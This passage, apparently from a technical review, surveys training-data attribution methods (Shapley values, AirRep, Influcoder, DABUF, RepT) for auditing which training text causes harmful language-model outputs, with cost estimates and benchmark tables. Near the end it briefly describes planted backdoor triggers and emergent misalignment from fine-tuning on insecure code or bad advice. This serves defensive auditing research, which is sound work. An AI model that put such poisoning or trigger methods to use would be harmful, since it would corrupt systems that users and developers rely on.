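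A proxy's training settings can matter as much as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reversed which version looked better. Across 23 datasets, a very low learning rate raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

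Their explanation is that, at low learning rates, the effect of an update depends mainly on whether the training data moves the model in a direction that improves its test score. At higher rates, a second term that grows with the square of the learning rate can outweigh this. The advice needs care in an audit, though, because a data team wants to know which dataset would be best after tuning, while an auditor wants to know how the data affected the model in the actual training run, with the settings the developer used.

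*LinMix* provides the best evidence for data sources. With 288 domains, a regression fitted to models of 30 million parameters ranked the results of 60- and 100-million-parameter models with a correlation of at least 0.95. The mixtures *LinMix* chose for 288 domains also improved the benchmark accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models by an average of 11% over the best nonlinear alternative, though Baniecki and colleagues trained each of these larger models only once.

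In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values for data sources from 64 random orders, using logistic regression as a proxy for a language model. They did not test whether the values transfer to a language model, and they acknowledge that the ranking of sources may change with scale or architecture. They found strong agreement between a source's estimated and realised usefulness, but both came from the same logistic regression, so the agreement is not evidence of transfer.

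An auditor who wants to divide responsibility among sources also needs accurate values, not just a correct ranking. If a proxy's probability of a harmful output rises by 0.01 and the target's rises by 0.40, the proxy's Shapley values add up to 0.01. Multiplying them all by 40 gives the right total, but the individual values are right only if each source has the same share of the effect in both models.

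### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The method needs far less compute if the auditor can assume that the harm entered after pretraining, because every run can start from the same pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that took about 235,000 GPU-hours to pretrain and about 4,000 to post-train, including fine-tuning. An audit that divided the post-training examples into twenty groups and trained on 200 subsets of those groups would take 400,000 GPU-hours at the model's full size, or 1.6 times the original pipeline. Auditing pretraining in the same way, without proxies, would take 23.5 million GPU-hours.

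The difference is sometimes smaller. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model built on an existing one. Its supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200 GPU-hours, almost half the roughly 35,000 used for continued pretraining. Training on 200 subsets of the fine-tuning data would therefore take 1.7 million GPU-hours. Neither model is at the frontier, where the proportions may differ.

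Valuing single examples is affordable only for small, narrow fine-tuning sets, like those researchers use to study emergent misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning on a set of 1,000 examples takes one GPU-hour. With the same rise of 0.40 and seed variation of 0.01 as before, reducing the error from the seeds to the size of the average value requires about 9,400 models. Training them would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, or $9,400 at $2 an hour. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average value would cost a hundred times as much.

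In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The reinforcement-learning run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* took only 763 GPU-hours, but a more basic problem than compute is that the model generates much of its own training data. If an auditor leaves out one task, the model learns something different and then makes different attempts at all the later tasks. The new run's data is not a subset of the original data, so there is no fixed list of examples to divide the blame among.

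One solution is to treat the tasks, or the rules for scoring them, as the players, and let the model generate new attempts in every run. This would also fit cases where a badly designed scoring rule caused the harm. But the attempts are random, which adds to the variation between runs, and generating them is inefficient. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of the chips' peak speed than pretraining does, because so much of the work is generating text.

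The alternative is to save the original attempts and train on subsets of those. That restores a fixed list, but it changes the training procedure, because each model learns from an earlier model's attempts instead of its own. The Shapley values would describe this substitute procedure, and could miss harm that arose because the original model kept building on its own earlier attempts.

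## Can Shapley values be computed for a language model without retraining it?

Shapley values can be computed without retraining the model, but only by changing the utility function. With the function described so far, finding a subset's utility means training a model on it. Several newer methods replace this with a calculation that needs few or no extra training runs. The results are still Shapley values, but how useful they are to an auditor depends on how closely the new utility function resembles the original.

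### One small game per training step

Each step of gradient descent takes a batch of documents, computes the gradient of each document's loss (the negative log-probability of its text), and moves the parameters a short way against the sum of these gradients. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues treat every step as a separate game among the documents in its batch. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, works as follows:

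1. Before step $t$, record how probable the current model finds the query's output.
2. For any subset of the batch, define its utility as the change in the output's log-probability if only that subset's gradients had moved the parameters.
3. Approximate this change with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its slope and, for more accuracy, its curvature.
4. Work out the Shapley values of the approximate game from a formula.
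5. Add up each document's values over all the steps that used it.

The last step relies on the linearity of Shapley values. The utility for the whole run is the sum of the utilities for the training steps, so each document's value for the run is the sum of its values for those steps. By the efficiency property, the values of all documents add up to the change in log-probability over the run, apart from the approximation error.

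If the expansion uses only the slope, the value of document $i$ is

$$\phi_i\approx\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,q)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,i)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, $w_t$ the parameters before the step, and $\ell$ the loss on the query $q$ or the document. (The original paper defines utility as the change in loss. The sign here is reversed so that a positive value still means a push towards the harmful output.) The dot product is positive if the parameter change that makes the document more probable also makes the harmful output more probable.

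This formula is identical to TracIn-Ideal, an influence score that Pruthi and co-authors proposed in 2020, so at first order game theory provides a justification for an existing score. The utility of a subset is now the sum of its documents' dot products, so a document adds the same amount whichever others are present. Its credit therefore doesn't depend on the order of arrival, and leave-one-out within the step would give the same number.

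### What the second-order term adds

Including the curvature makes the documents in a batch interact. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of document $i$, $g_q$ for that of the query and $H_q$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss, the value from one step becomes

$$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H_q\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

Suppose a batch contains two identical documents, and the slope alone predicts that each raises the log-probability by 0.10. Because of the curvature, one document alone would raise it by only 0.09, and both together by 0.16. The second-order formula gives each document 0.08, which adds up to the correct total of 0.16. The first-order values add up to 0.20, and leave-one-out within the step gives 0.07 each, or 0.14 in total.

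This sharing happens only within a batch. Across batches, In-Run Data Shapley in effect follows a single order of arrival, the one in which the run happened to process the data. Of the near-duplicates A and B, whichever the run reaches first therefore gets the full 0.40 and the other gets nothing, whereas Shapley values from retraining would give each 0.20. (Whether an auditor should want values for this one run or for the average run is a separate question.)

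### Speed, accuracy and results on GPT-2

Computing a separate gradient for each document would slow training enormously. Wang and colleagues avoid this with an algebraic shortcut. In a linear layer, a gradient is the product of two short lists of numbers: the layer's inputs, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. The dot product of two gradients is therefore

$$(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

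where $a$ stands for the inputs and $b$ for the derivatives. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a dot product of a million terms with two of a thousand. (For text, the calculation sums over pairs of tokens.) Ordinary training already computes both lists, so it is enough to add the query to each batch.

Computing first-order Shapley values while training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a single graphics processor added almost no time. Computing second-order values roughly doubled the training time. Both methods were more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients one by one.

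To check the Taylor expansion, the researchers compared estimated and actual changes in loss for random subsets of a batch. After they dropped the most extreme fifth of the results, the average error was below 10% at first order and below 4% at second order. At a learning rate ten times higher, the figures were 5% and 2%. These errors are for the utility of one step and do not show how close the final values come to Shapley values from retraining. The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but the GPT-2 run used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter. The values therefore might not add up to the actual change in loss over the run.

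The best evidence that the values are meaningful comes from a retraining experiment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, an open collection of pretraining text, and used ordinary held-out text, rather than harmful content, as the queries. About 16% of the training documents received negative second-order values, meaning that they made the held-out text less probable. A new model trained without these documents needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Some of the removed documents were of poor quality, and others may have been unlike the held-out text.

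In a second experiment, which is closer to an audit, GPT-4 rewrote three training documents to varying degrees. The researchers used each rewritten text as a query to see where the original ranked among some 320,000 documents. When the new text shared only a general topic with the original, the original ranked 146th on average by first-order values, 142nd by second-order values and 292nd by influence functions. A search based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. Gradients can thus connect texts with little common wording, although the correct rank is unknown. The second-order term made little difference here or in the retraining experiment, where first-order values gave about the same speed-up.

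### Whole languages as players

In-Run Data Shapley can also value large groups of documents by adding up the values of the individual documents. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated ten languages in a pretraining mix as players and defined utility as the reduction in test loss on one target language. Computing exact values would have required pretraining 1,023 models. They instead used In-Run Data Shapley on a single run of a 50-million-parameter model, and report that its estimates are close to the exact values.

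That result is encouraging for audits of sources, but it may not extend to single documents. A language's text is spread over the whole run, so the order in which the run reaches particular documents should matter less for a language than for a single document. The two games also seem to differ slightly. Cao and colleagues define theirs by training on a fixed amount of data split equally among the chosen languages, so leaving out one language appears to mean more text from the others. In-Run Data Shapley leaves out a language's updates without replacing them.

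For six of the languages, values from models with 50 million and 243 million parameters had a correlation of 0.999, or 0.989 when each language's effect on itself was excluded. This supports the use of small proxy models, but the values had been rescaled so that the most helpful language for each target scored 1. The comparison therefore does not show that the total to be divided stays the same. Predictions based on the small model's values very closely matched the test loss of models with up to 1.46 billion parameters on new mixtures.

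### Harmful outputs usually turn up later

In-Run Data Shapley needs the query at every training step, but developers often discover a harmful output only after training, or after release. A developer could prepare a set of harmful prompts and replies and use them as queries during the run, but this covers only the harms somebody thought of beforehand.

For a query that arrives after training, the exact method is to repeat the training run with the same data in the same order, which takes about as much compute as the original run. This is roughly ten times the compute estimated earlier for valuing twenty sources with 200 small proxies, but it gives a value for every document and can handle many queries at once.

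Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. An existing version of TracIn computes the gradients of all training documents at each checkpoint. If the original run passed through the data once, using ten checkpoints takes about as much compute as ten training runs. An auditor with a shortlist of suspect documents could use far less compute, but would not get the total over the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues also warn that the results can depend heavily on which checkpoints the auditor uses.

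*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to answer queries that arrive after training without repeating the run. The method saves a compressed gradient for each document during training, then works backwards through the run to calculate how later steps amplified or erased each document's effect. It stores the result for each document as a list of numbers called a data value embedding. A document's score for a new query is the dot product of its embedding and the query's gradient. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes, so the full Pile would need about 17 terabytes.

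These scores estimate leave-one-out values for one particular run, not Shapley values. They estimate the effect of skipping a document at one step and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Like ordinary leave-one-out scores, they would be about zero for A and B.

### Replacing fine-tuning with a kernel

FreeShap, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, stays closer to the original game. The kernel regression that stands in for each fine-tuning run starts from the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between examples. Two examples are similar if a small change to the pretrained model's parameters would affect its outputs on both in similar ways. The prediction for a query $x$ after fine-tuning on subset $S$ is then approximately

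$$f_S(x)=K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

where $K(x,S)$ holds the similarities between the query and the examples in $S$, $K(S,S)$ those among the examples themselves, and $Y_S$ their labels. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so near-duplicates do not count twice. The full table needs computing only once, since each subset uses a selection of its rows and columns. FreeShap combines this with truncated permutation sampling.

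Wang and colleagues compared FreeShap's values with Shapley values computed by actually fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on 500 examples. Across four text-classification tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73. For a rival shortcut that fine-tunes for a single pass through the data, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58.

They also tested how stable the sign of a score is, which matters to an auditor who needs to know whether a document promoted or suppressed an output. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets for the same task and counted the examples whose score changed sign at least once:

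| Task | Leave-one-out, 500 examples | FreeShap, 500 examples | Leave-one-out, 2,000 examples | FreeShap, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86% | 30% | 90% | 46% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 98% | 18% | 100% | 44% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 96% | 28% | 90% | 48% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 86% | 56% | 78% | 66% |

FreeShap was more stable than leave-one-out in every case shown except SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where 50% of FreeShap's scores changed sign, compared with 38% of the leave-one-out scores. But FreeShap's signs were still unreliable for about half of the examples in the larger sets. On all four tasks it was less stable with 2,000 examples than with 500, and real fine-tuning sets are often larger than that.

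The researchers also applied FreeShap to Llama 2, a much larger model, but again only for classification, and they leave text generation to future work. One obstacle is the size of the table, which has a row for every combination of example and possible label. If the labels were a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 examples would need 100 million rows and $10^{16}$ entries, even with only one token to predict per example.

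### Alignment data

Developers often fine-tune models on preference data, in which each item contains a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, show how to value $n$ sources of such data with only $n$ fine-tuned models, one per source. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_i$ the same for the model fine-tuned on source $i$. The log-probability after training on subset $S$ is then

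$$\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\big[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

plus an unknown amount that is the same for every reply to that prompt. This amount cancels when an auditor compares two replies. Suppose the original model's log-probability for a harmful reply is 3 below that for a refusal. Training on source A alone narrows the gap to 1, and training on source B alone narrows it to 2. Training on both should then close the gap completely.

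If the utility is this gap, the game is additive, as in the first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley. The Shapley values are 2 for A and 1 for B, and each comes from one fine-tuned model. Averaging over subsets matters only when the utility is not additive. Tamine and colleagues used such a utility. For each subset, they found the highest-scoring reply from a fixed list and rated it with a separate reward model.

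The formula is exact only if training reaches a perfect optimum. Using nine sources and four small language models, the researchers compared its predictions with results from models trained on three, six or all nine sources. The predictions were never off by more than twice the usual variation between training runs with different seeds. In-Run Data Shapley's GPT-2 experiments include no such direct test of the subset utilities.

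However, the game assumes training on one source after another, with each stage measured relative to the model from the previous stage. If A and B were copies of the same dataset, the second stage would ideally move the model as far as the first did, and both sources would get full credit. In ordinary training on the pooled data, the second copy would ideally change nothing. The values could therefore mislead an auditor if the developer mixed all the sources together.

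### Contributors to image generators

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of contributors to an image generator, such as artists or brands, without retraining the model on any subset of them. A subset's utility is a score for the images that the full model produces when its prompts mention only the contributors in that subset. Leaving out an artist therefore removes the prompts that name the artist, but the model keeps anything it learned about painting in general from the artist's work.

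Lu and colleagues then fit decision trees to the utilities of several hundred subsets and calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly. They distinguish two sources of error. The trees may fit the new game imperfectly, and the new game may differ from the one defined by retraining. Using more subsets reduces only the first error. To measure the combined effect, they computed the linear datamodelling score with models trained on random halves of the contributors. The score ranged from 0.32 to 0.80 across five measures of image quality and variety, higher than for any other method they tested.

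They also carried out something close to a full audit. An image generator fine-tuned on skin photographs from ten hospitals had learned a false association between a patient's sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21 in its images. SurrogateSHAP gave one hospital most of the responsibility. Retraining without that hospital reduced the correlation to 0.0005, while removing the hospital with the strongest association in its own labels reduced it only to 0.11. (The significance level printed beside the 0.0005 is impossible for so small a correlation, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.)

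The method works here because the utility covers a whole collection of images. It cannot trace a single harmful reply, because the full model's output for a fixed prompt is the same whichever contributors are in the subset. Every contributor would therefore have a value of zero.

### Could these values train an explainer?

An explainer can learn from noisy labels if their errors average out, but it reproduces any bias in them. SurrogateSHAP's errors would not average out, because sampling more subsets does not narrow the gap between its game and retraining. An explainer would add little to the alignment method, because scoring a new prompt and reply with a handful of models already gives the values.

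For classifiers, FreeShap could supply the labels used to train the explainer. It can compute utilities for huge numbers of subsets and queries, which could be turned into rough Shapley estimates for ordinary regression or used in Fast-DataShapley's least-squares loss. The explainer would then learn the kernel's Shapley values, not those of real fine-tuning.

In-Run Data Shapley is the most interesting candidate for language models. Its main drawback is that the queries must be prepared in advance. An explainer trained on its values for those queries could remove this drawback by predicting values for a harmful output discovered later, provided the new output resembles the prepared ones.

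The labels would even be unbiased if a run passed through the data once, in random order, one document at a time and at a constant learning rate, and if the order did not affect the resulting model. After $k$ documents, the model would then be the one that training on those $k$ documents alone would produce. Each document's credit would be its marginal contribution when added to the documents before it, so a single run would provide one complete order for permutation sampling. An explainer that could not distinguish A from B would then learn to give each 0.20.

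Real training runs depart from these conditions. The learning rate rises and falls, and the order of the data matters. Using data value embeddings, Wang and colleagues found that documents from the very beginning and later part of training influenced the final model more than those in between. If the order is random, much of this timing effect becomes noise that an explainer can average out. But if a developer saves certain kinds of text for the end of training, the timing affects all documents of that kind in the same way, and the explainer would learn the distortion as if it were a property of the text.

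## How well do learned attribution models find harmful training text?

No one seems to have published a test of a least-squares Shapley explainer on harmful outputs from a language model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a related explainer on models that answer questions about images, but it scores pieces of the model's input rather than training examples.

The closest evidence comes from learned encoders, which are networks that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a simple calculation can compare two texts. Two recent encoders, AirRep and Influcoder, predict how strongly a training example influenced a query. They are amortised, like a Shapley explainer, but they do not predict Shapley values.

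### AirRep learns from real fine-tuning runs

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, built AirRep from an existing text encoder with 30 million parameters. They produced its training data as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 training examples and 10,000 queries from a large collection of instructions or conversations.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each.
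3. Fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters, on each subset.
4. Record the loss of every copy on every query.
5. Repeat all this 100 times, which gives 10,000 fine-tuned models.

AirRep scores a whole subset at once. If $e_q$ is the embedding of the query and $e_i$ that of training example $i$, the score of subset $S$ is

$$f(q,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,(e_q\cdot e_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e_q\cdot e_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|e_q\cdot e_j|}$$

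The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and are largest for the examples most strongly related to the query. This is called attention pooling. Suppose one example in a subset of 1,000 has a dot product of 4 with the query and the others have 0. A plain average would give that example 0.1% of the weight, but attention pooling gives it about 5%. Sun, Liu and colleagues chose this design because they found that each query depends on only a few training examples and the rest add noise.

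Training compares two subsets at a time. If the model fine-tuned on one subset had a lower loss on the query than the model fine-tuned on the other, training pushes the first subset's score above the second's. Pairs with nearly equal losses are ignored, because the difference could come from random variation between runs.

Fast-DataShapley and AirRep both learn from the results of training on random subsets, but AirRep's scores are hard to convert into Shapley values. All its subsets have 1,000 examples, so the encoder never learns what happens as a dataset grows, and the training loss determines only the order of the scores. An auditor could use AirRep to rank data sources, but not to divide a 0.40 rise in probability among them.

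AirRep computes scores from the text, so it can learn from just 100 models for each block of 100,000 examples. An explainer with a separate output for each example would need far more models.

### What AirRep's accuracy means

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS) mentioned earlier. For each evaluation dataset, they drew 100 new random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_{100}$, fine-tuned the target model on each, and recorded the actual result $r_q(S_j)$ for every query. The score for a query is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted results:

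$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\big(\{r_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{100},\ \{f(q,S_j)\}_{j=1}^{100}\big)$$

They then averaged this over all queries. A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions are useless. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, as in the paper. LoGra and LESS are gradient-based methods. LoGra is a form of influence function that compresses the gradients to save storage. LESS takes the gradients of a small set of added parameters, adjusts those gradients for the optimiser, and then compares them.

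| Method | Average over four datasets | SafeRLHF only | Numbers stored per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 26.2 | 46.1 | 384 |
| LoGra | 18.5 | 26.8 | 18,432 |
| LESS | 16.2 | 25.6 | 8,196 |
| AirRep's encoder before training | 7.7 | 26.8 | 384 |

AirRep did best on all four datasets, none of which were used to train it. Most of the gain came from training the encoder, which raised the average score from 7.7 to 19.8 even with simple averaging instead of attention pooling.

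Still, 26.2 is a modest score. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a method with this correlation would be right about 59% of the time when choosing which of two random subsets makes the query more probable, compared with 56% for LoGra and 50% for random guessing. Part of the shortfall comes from random variation between training runs.

SafeRLHF is the dataset most relevant to harmful text, since it contains replies that annotators labelled as safe or unsafe. AirRep's LDS was highest there, but it did less well on a second test, in which Sun, Liu and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the query. The labels matched for 87.2% of queries with AirRep, 83.2% with LoGra and 90.6% with the encoder before training. Learning to predict influence had therefore made the encoder slightly worse at separating safe from unsafe text. The researchers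 suggest that this was because its training conversations contained nothing harmful.

AirRep also worked for larger models in the same family. On one of the datasets, an encoder trained only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient-based methods, which needed far more compute. This further supports using small proxy models.

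The paper also estimates that, including training, AirRep and LoGra both take 5.6 GPU-hours to process about 475,000 examples, and that AirRep is faster beyond that point. But this estimate compares a version of AirRep trained on only about 100,000 examples with a smaller version of LoGra, whose average LDS was 13.8. The AirRep that scored 26.2 used about 10 million examples. If the training compute grew in proportion, AirRep would become faster overall only after processing tens of millions of examples. A developer who can reuse an encoder that someone else has trained avoids this compute.

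### Influcoder learns from gradients

*Influcoder* first calculates gradients of the target model's loss for a sample of training examples and queries, and uses the cosine similarity of two gradients as an estimate of one text's influence on the other. It then trains a small encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings from the text alone. The set-up is much quicker than AirRep's because it needs no fine-tuning runs on subsets, but the encoder learns from another estimate of influence rather than from the results of retraining.

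Its toxicity test comes from *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025). The test uses two pools of about 10,000 conversations, each with 66 toxic examples mixed in. One pool also contains conversations in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. Each method receives some toxic reference examples as queries and must rank the toxic conversations in the pool above the rest. The target model was Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters.

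| Method | Area, no refusals | Area, with refusals | Minutes, no refusals | Minutes, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder, including set-up | 0.714 | 0.646 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.689 | 0.631 | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Influcoder's encoder before training | 0.554 | 0.544 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.295 | 0.292 | not given | not given |

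Influcoder scored close to LESS in roughly a tenth of the time. The gap of 0.013 in the pool with refusals is too small to mean much, because LESS's own score rose from 0.659 to 0.734 when Jiao and colleagues ran it on the same task with the same model. The encoder already scored about 0.55 before any training on influence, which means much of the final score reflects ordinary similarity between toxic texts. Influcoder's training data also included toxic conversations from other collections, which AirRep's did not.

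### Reading the top of the list

The "area" in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. As a reviewer reads down the ranking, precision is the share of documents read so far that are toxic, and recall is the share of all toxic documents found so far. The area is roughly the average of the precision at each point where the reviewer reaches a toxic document. If there are three toxic documents, in positions 1, 3 and 6, the precision at those points is 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the area is about 0.72. A random ordering of Influcoder's pools would give less than 0.01.

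A similar experiment gives an idea of how many toxic documents are near the top of the list when the area is 0.65, though the area alone does not determine that number. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid about the same number of toxic examples from the same collection among some 41,600 harmless conversations. With one target model, their method, DABUF, had an area of 0.64, and the first 100 documents on its list included 53 toxic ones, or 80% of the total. A reviewer who stopped there would have missed the other 13.

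A reviewer could read these 100 documents in an afternoon, but the workload depends on the size of the pool. The 47 harmless documents are about 0.1% of all the harmless ones. A pool a thousand times larger would hold about 42 million documents, which is still small for a pretraining set. If it had the same toxic documents and the same kind of harmless text, about 47,000 harmless documents would rank as high, and the reviewer would have to read all of them to find the same 53 toxic ones.

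### Classifiers that ignore the model

AirRep and Influcoder have to beat moderation classifiers as well as other attribution methods. A moderation classifier is a model trained to judge whether text is unsafe, and a developer can use one if the harm is visible in the text. It uses no information about the model under audit. Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods with moderation classifiers on three collections of unsafe examples, each of which made up less than 1% of the training data. The table gives average areas under the precision-recall curve.

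| Method | No refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of hidden states, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.627 | 0.372 |

Comparing hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, gave nearly perfect results with the largest model when no refusals were present. With refusals present, the area under the curve fell to 0.585. LESS also lost a lot of accuracy, while the classifiers were almost unaffected. A refusal has the same topic and wording as a harmful example but teaches the opposite behaviour. An auditor who deleted refusals would remove the training that makes the model decline harmful requests.

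DABUF did better against the classifiers. Its training data included refusals, and on one of its two collections of unsafe examples it had an area under the curve of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for Wildguard. On the other, Wildguard scored 0.86 and DABUF 0.74. However, DABUF itself relies on a classifier, Llama Guard, to find fewer than 200 suspicious documents. People check these, and DABUF then uses the ones confirmed as unsafe as queries to find more.

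### Starting from the model's own output

DABUF uses this indirect approach because attribution often fails when the query is one of the model's own long replies. An audit would normally start from such a reply.

Jiao and colleagues found that LESS was much worse at finding hidden unsafe training examples when the queries were Pythia-1B's own unsafe replies. In their main tests, the queries were unsafe examples from the same collections as the hidden ones. Using the model's replies instead cut the area for LESS from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, about what a random ordering would score. On the third collection, it fell from 0.388 to 0.097.

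Pan and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary language in long replies. A harmful reply may contain a few harmful phrases among hundreds of common words, and the gradient adds up the contributions of all of them. In *Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), for example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the reply to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining.

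The results in Influcoder's table therefore probably overstate how well it would do in an audit, since its queries were also toxic reference examples. A Shapley explainer could have the same problem if its utility is the log-probability of an entire reply. Defining the utility by the harmful phrases alone might fix this, though someone would first have to mark them.

Short outputs are easier to trace. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict people's occupations from 10,000 biographies, with 150 gender-biased examples added. They used the models' biased predictions, each only a word or two long, as queries. The first 100 documents on DABUF's list included 61 of the biased examples with one model and 67 with another.

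### Retraining after removal

Finding toxic documents is useful to an auditor mainly if removing them makes the model safer. Jiao and colleagues tested this by removing the 30 documents each method ranked highest, in the setting without refusals, and fine-tuning again. Another language model then judged the new model's replies to unsafe prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these are the percentages of replies that received the worst possible safety rating:

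| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without hidden-state similarity's top 30 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without Wildguard's top 30 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| No unsafe examples at all | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Removing the documents chosen by LESS gave the safest model in every column except XSTest, where the model trained on no unsafe examples was safer. Hidden-state similarity was the best method for finding unsafe documents, but filtering with it gave a less safe model than filtering with LESS in all three columns. On JailbreakBench, that model was less safe than the one trained with no filtering. The documents that look most harmful may therefore not be the ones that do most to make a model harmful, which is an argument for attribution over classification.

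The individual figures in the table are not very reliable. The XSTest percentages appear to come from only ten prompts with five replies each. On ToxicChat, removing 30 of the 97 unsafe examples seems to have worked better than removing all of them, which is hard to explain except by random variation between training runs. The pattern across experiments is more convincing. Jiao and colleagues compared filtering methods on three models and three collections, and LESS gave the lowest rate of unsafe replies in all nine comparisons.

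DABUF produced the same pattern in four further comparisons. In one, training on all the data made Llama-3-8B give unsafe replies to 50% of 20 test prompts from one collection. After Pan and colleagues removed DABUF's top 100 documents, the rate was 5%, compared with 15% for Wildguard, a difference of only two replies. The papers also share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Why planted examples are easier than a real audit

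In the Influcoder, DATE-LM and DABUF toxicity tests, researchers planted plainly harmful text in harmless data and checked whether a method could find it. This gives them a known right answer, but it also makes the task easier. The planted examples usually come from a single collection, so they resemble each other and differ from the data around them. The queries often come from that collection too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real unsafe data would probably be more varied, with different examples causing different kinds of harm.

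Tests of representation gradient tracing (RepT), introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, show that finding harmful training text can be easy. RepT needs no learned explainer. It describes each example by the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how the model would have to change its internal representation to begin the reply. It then compares the query's description with that of each training example.

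In the main test, 250 harmful examples were hidden among 4,750 ordinary instructions. With Llama-2-7B as the target, an average of 99.6% of the 100 documents RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 14.5% for LoGra. RepT reached 98.5% even with a 70-billion-parameter model. But one document in twenty was harmful, and the researchers did not add refusals to the harmless ones. Hidden-state similarity also looked nearly perfect in DATE-LM under such conditions but lost accuracy when refusals were present, and RepT might too.

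RepT was just as accurate in a less obvious case, where a short trigger at the start of a prompt made the model change the sentiment of its reply. However, the same trigger appeared in all the planted examples and in the queries, and a real auditor could not count on such a consistent clue. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) also used planted triggers in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* to test an attribution method that needs no learned explainer and works on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

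Methods that find the same planted examples can also rank nearly everything else differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings of 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and found negligible correlation between rankings from gradients and rankings from general-purpose text embeddings. Success at finding planted toxic text is therefore weak evidence that a method would correctly rank the rest of a training set, where the less obvious causes of harm would be.

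Emergent misalignment is a better test of attribution, because its training examples can look harmless or merely wrong. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, including bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the single output in an influence function with a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait such as "evil". This lets an auditor look for the causes of a general behaviour instead of one reply.

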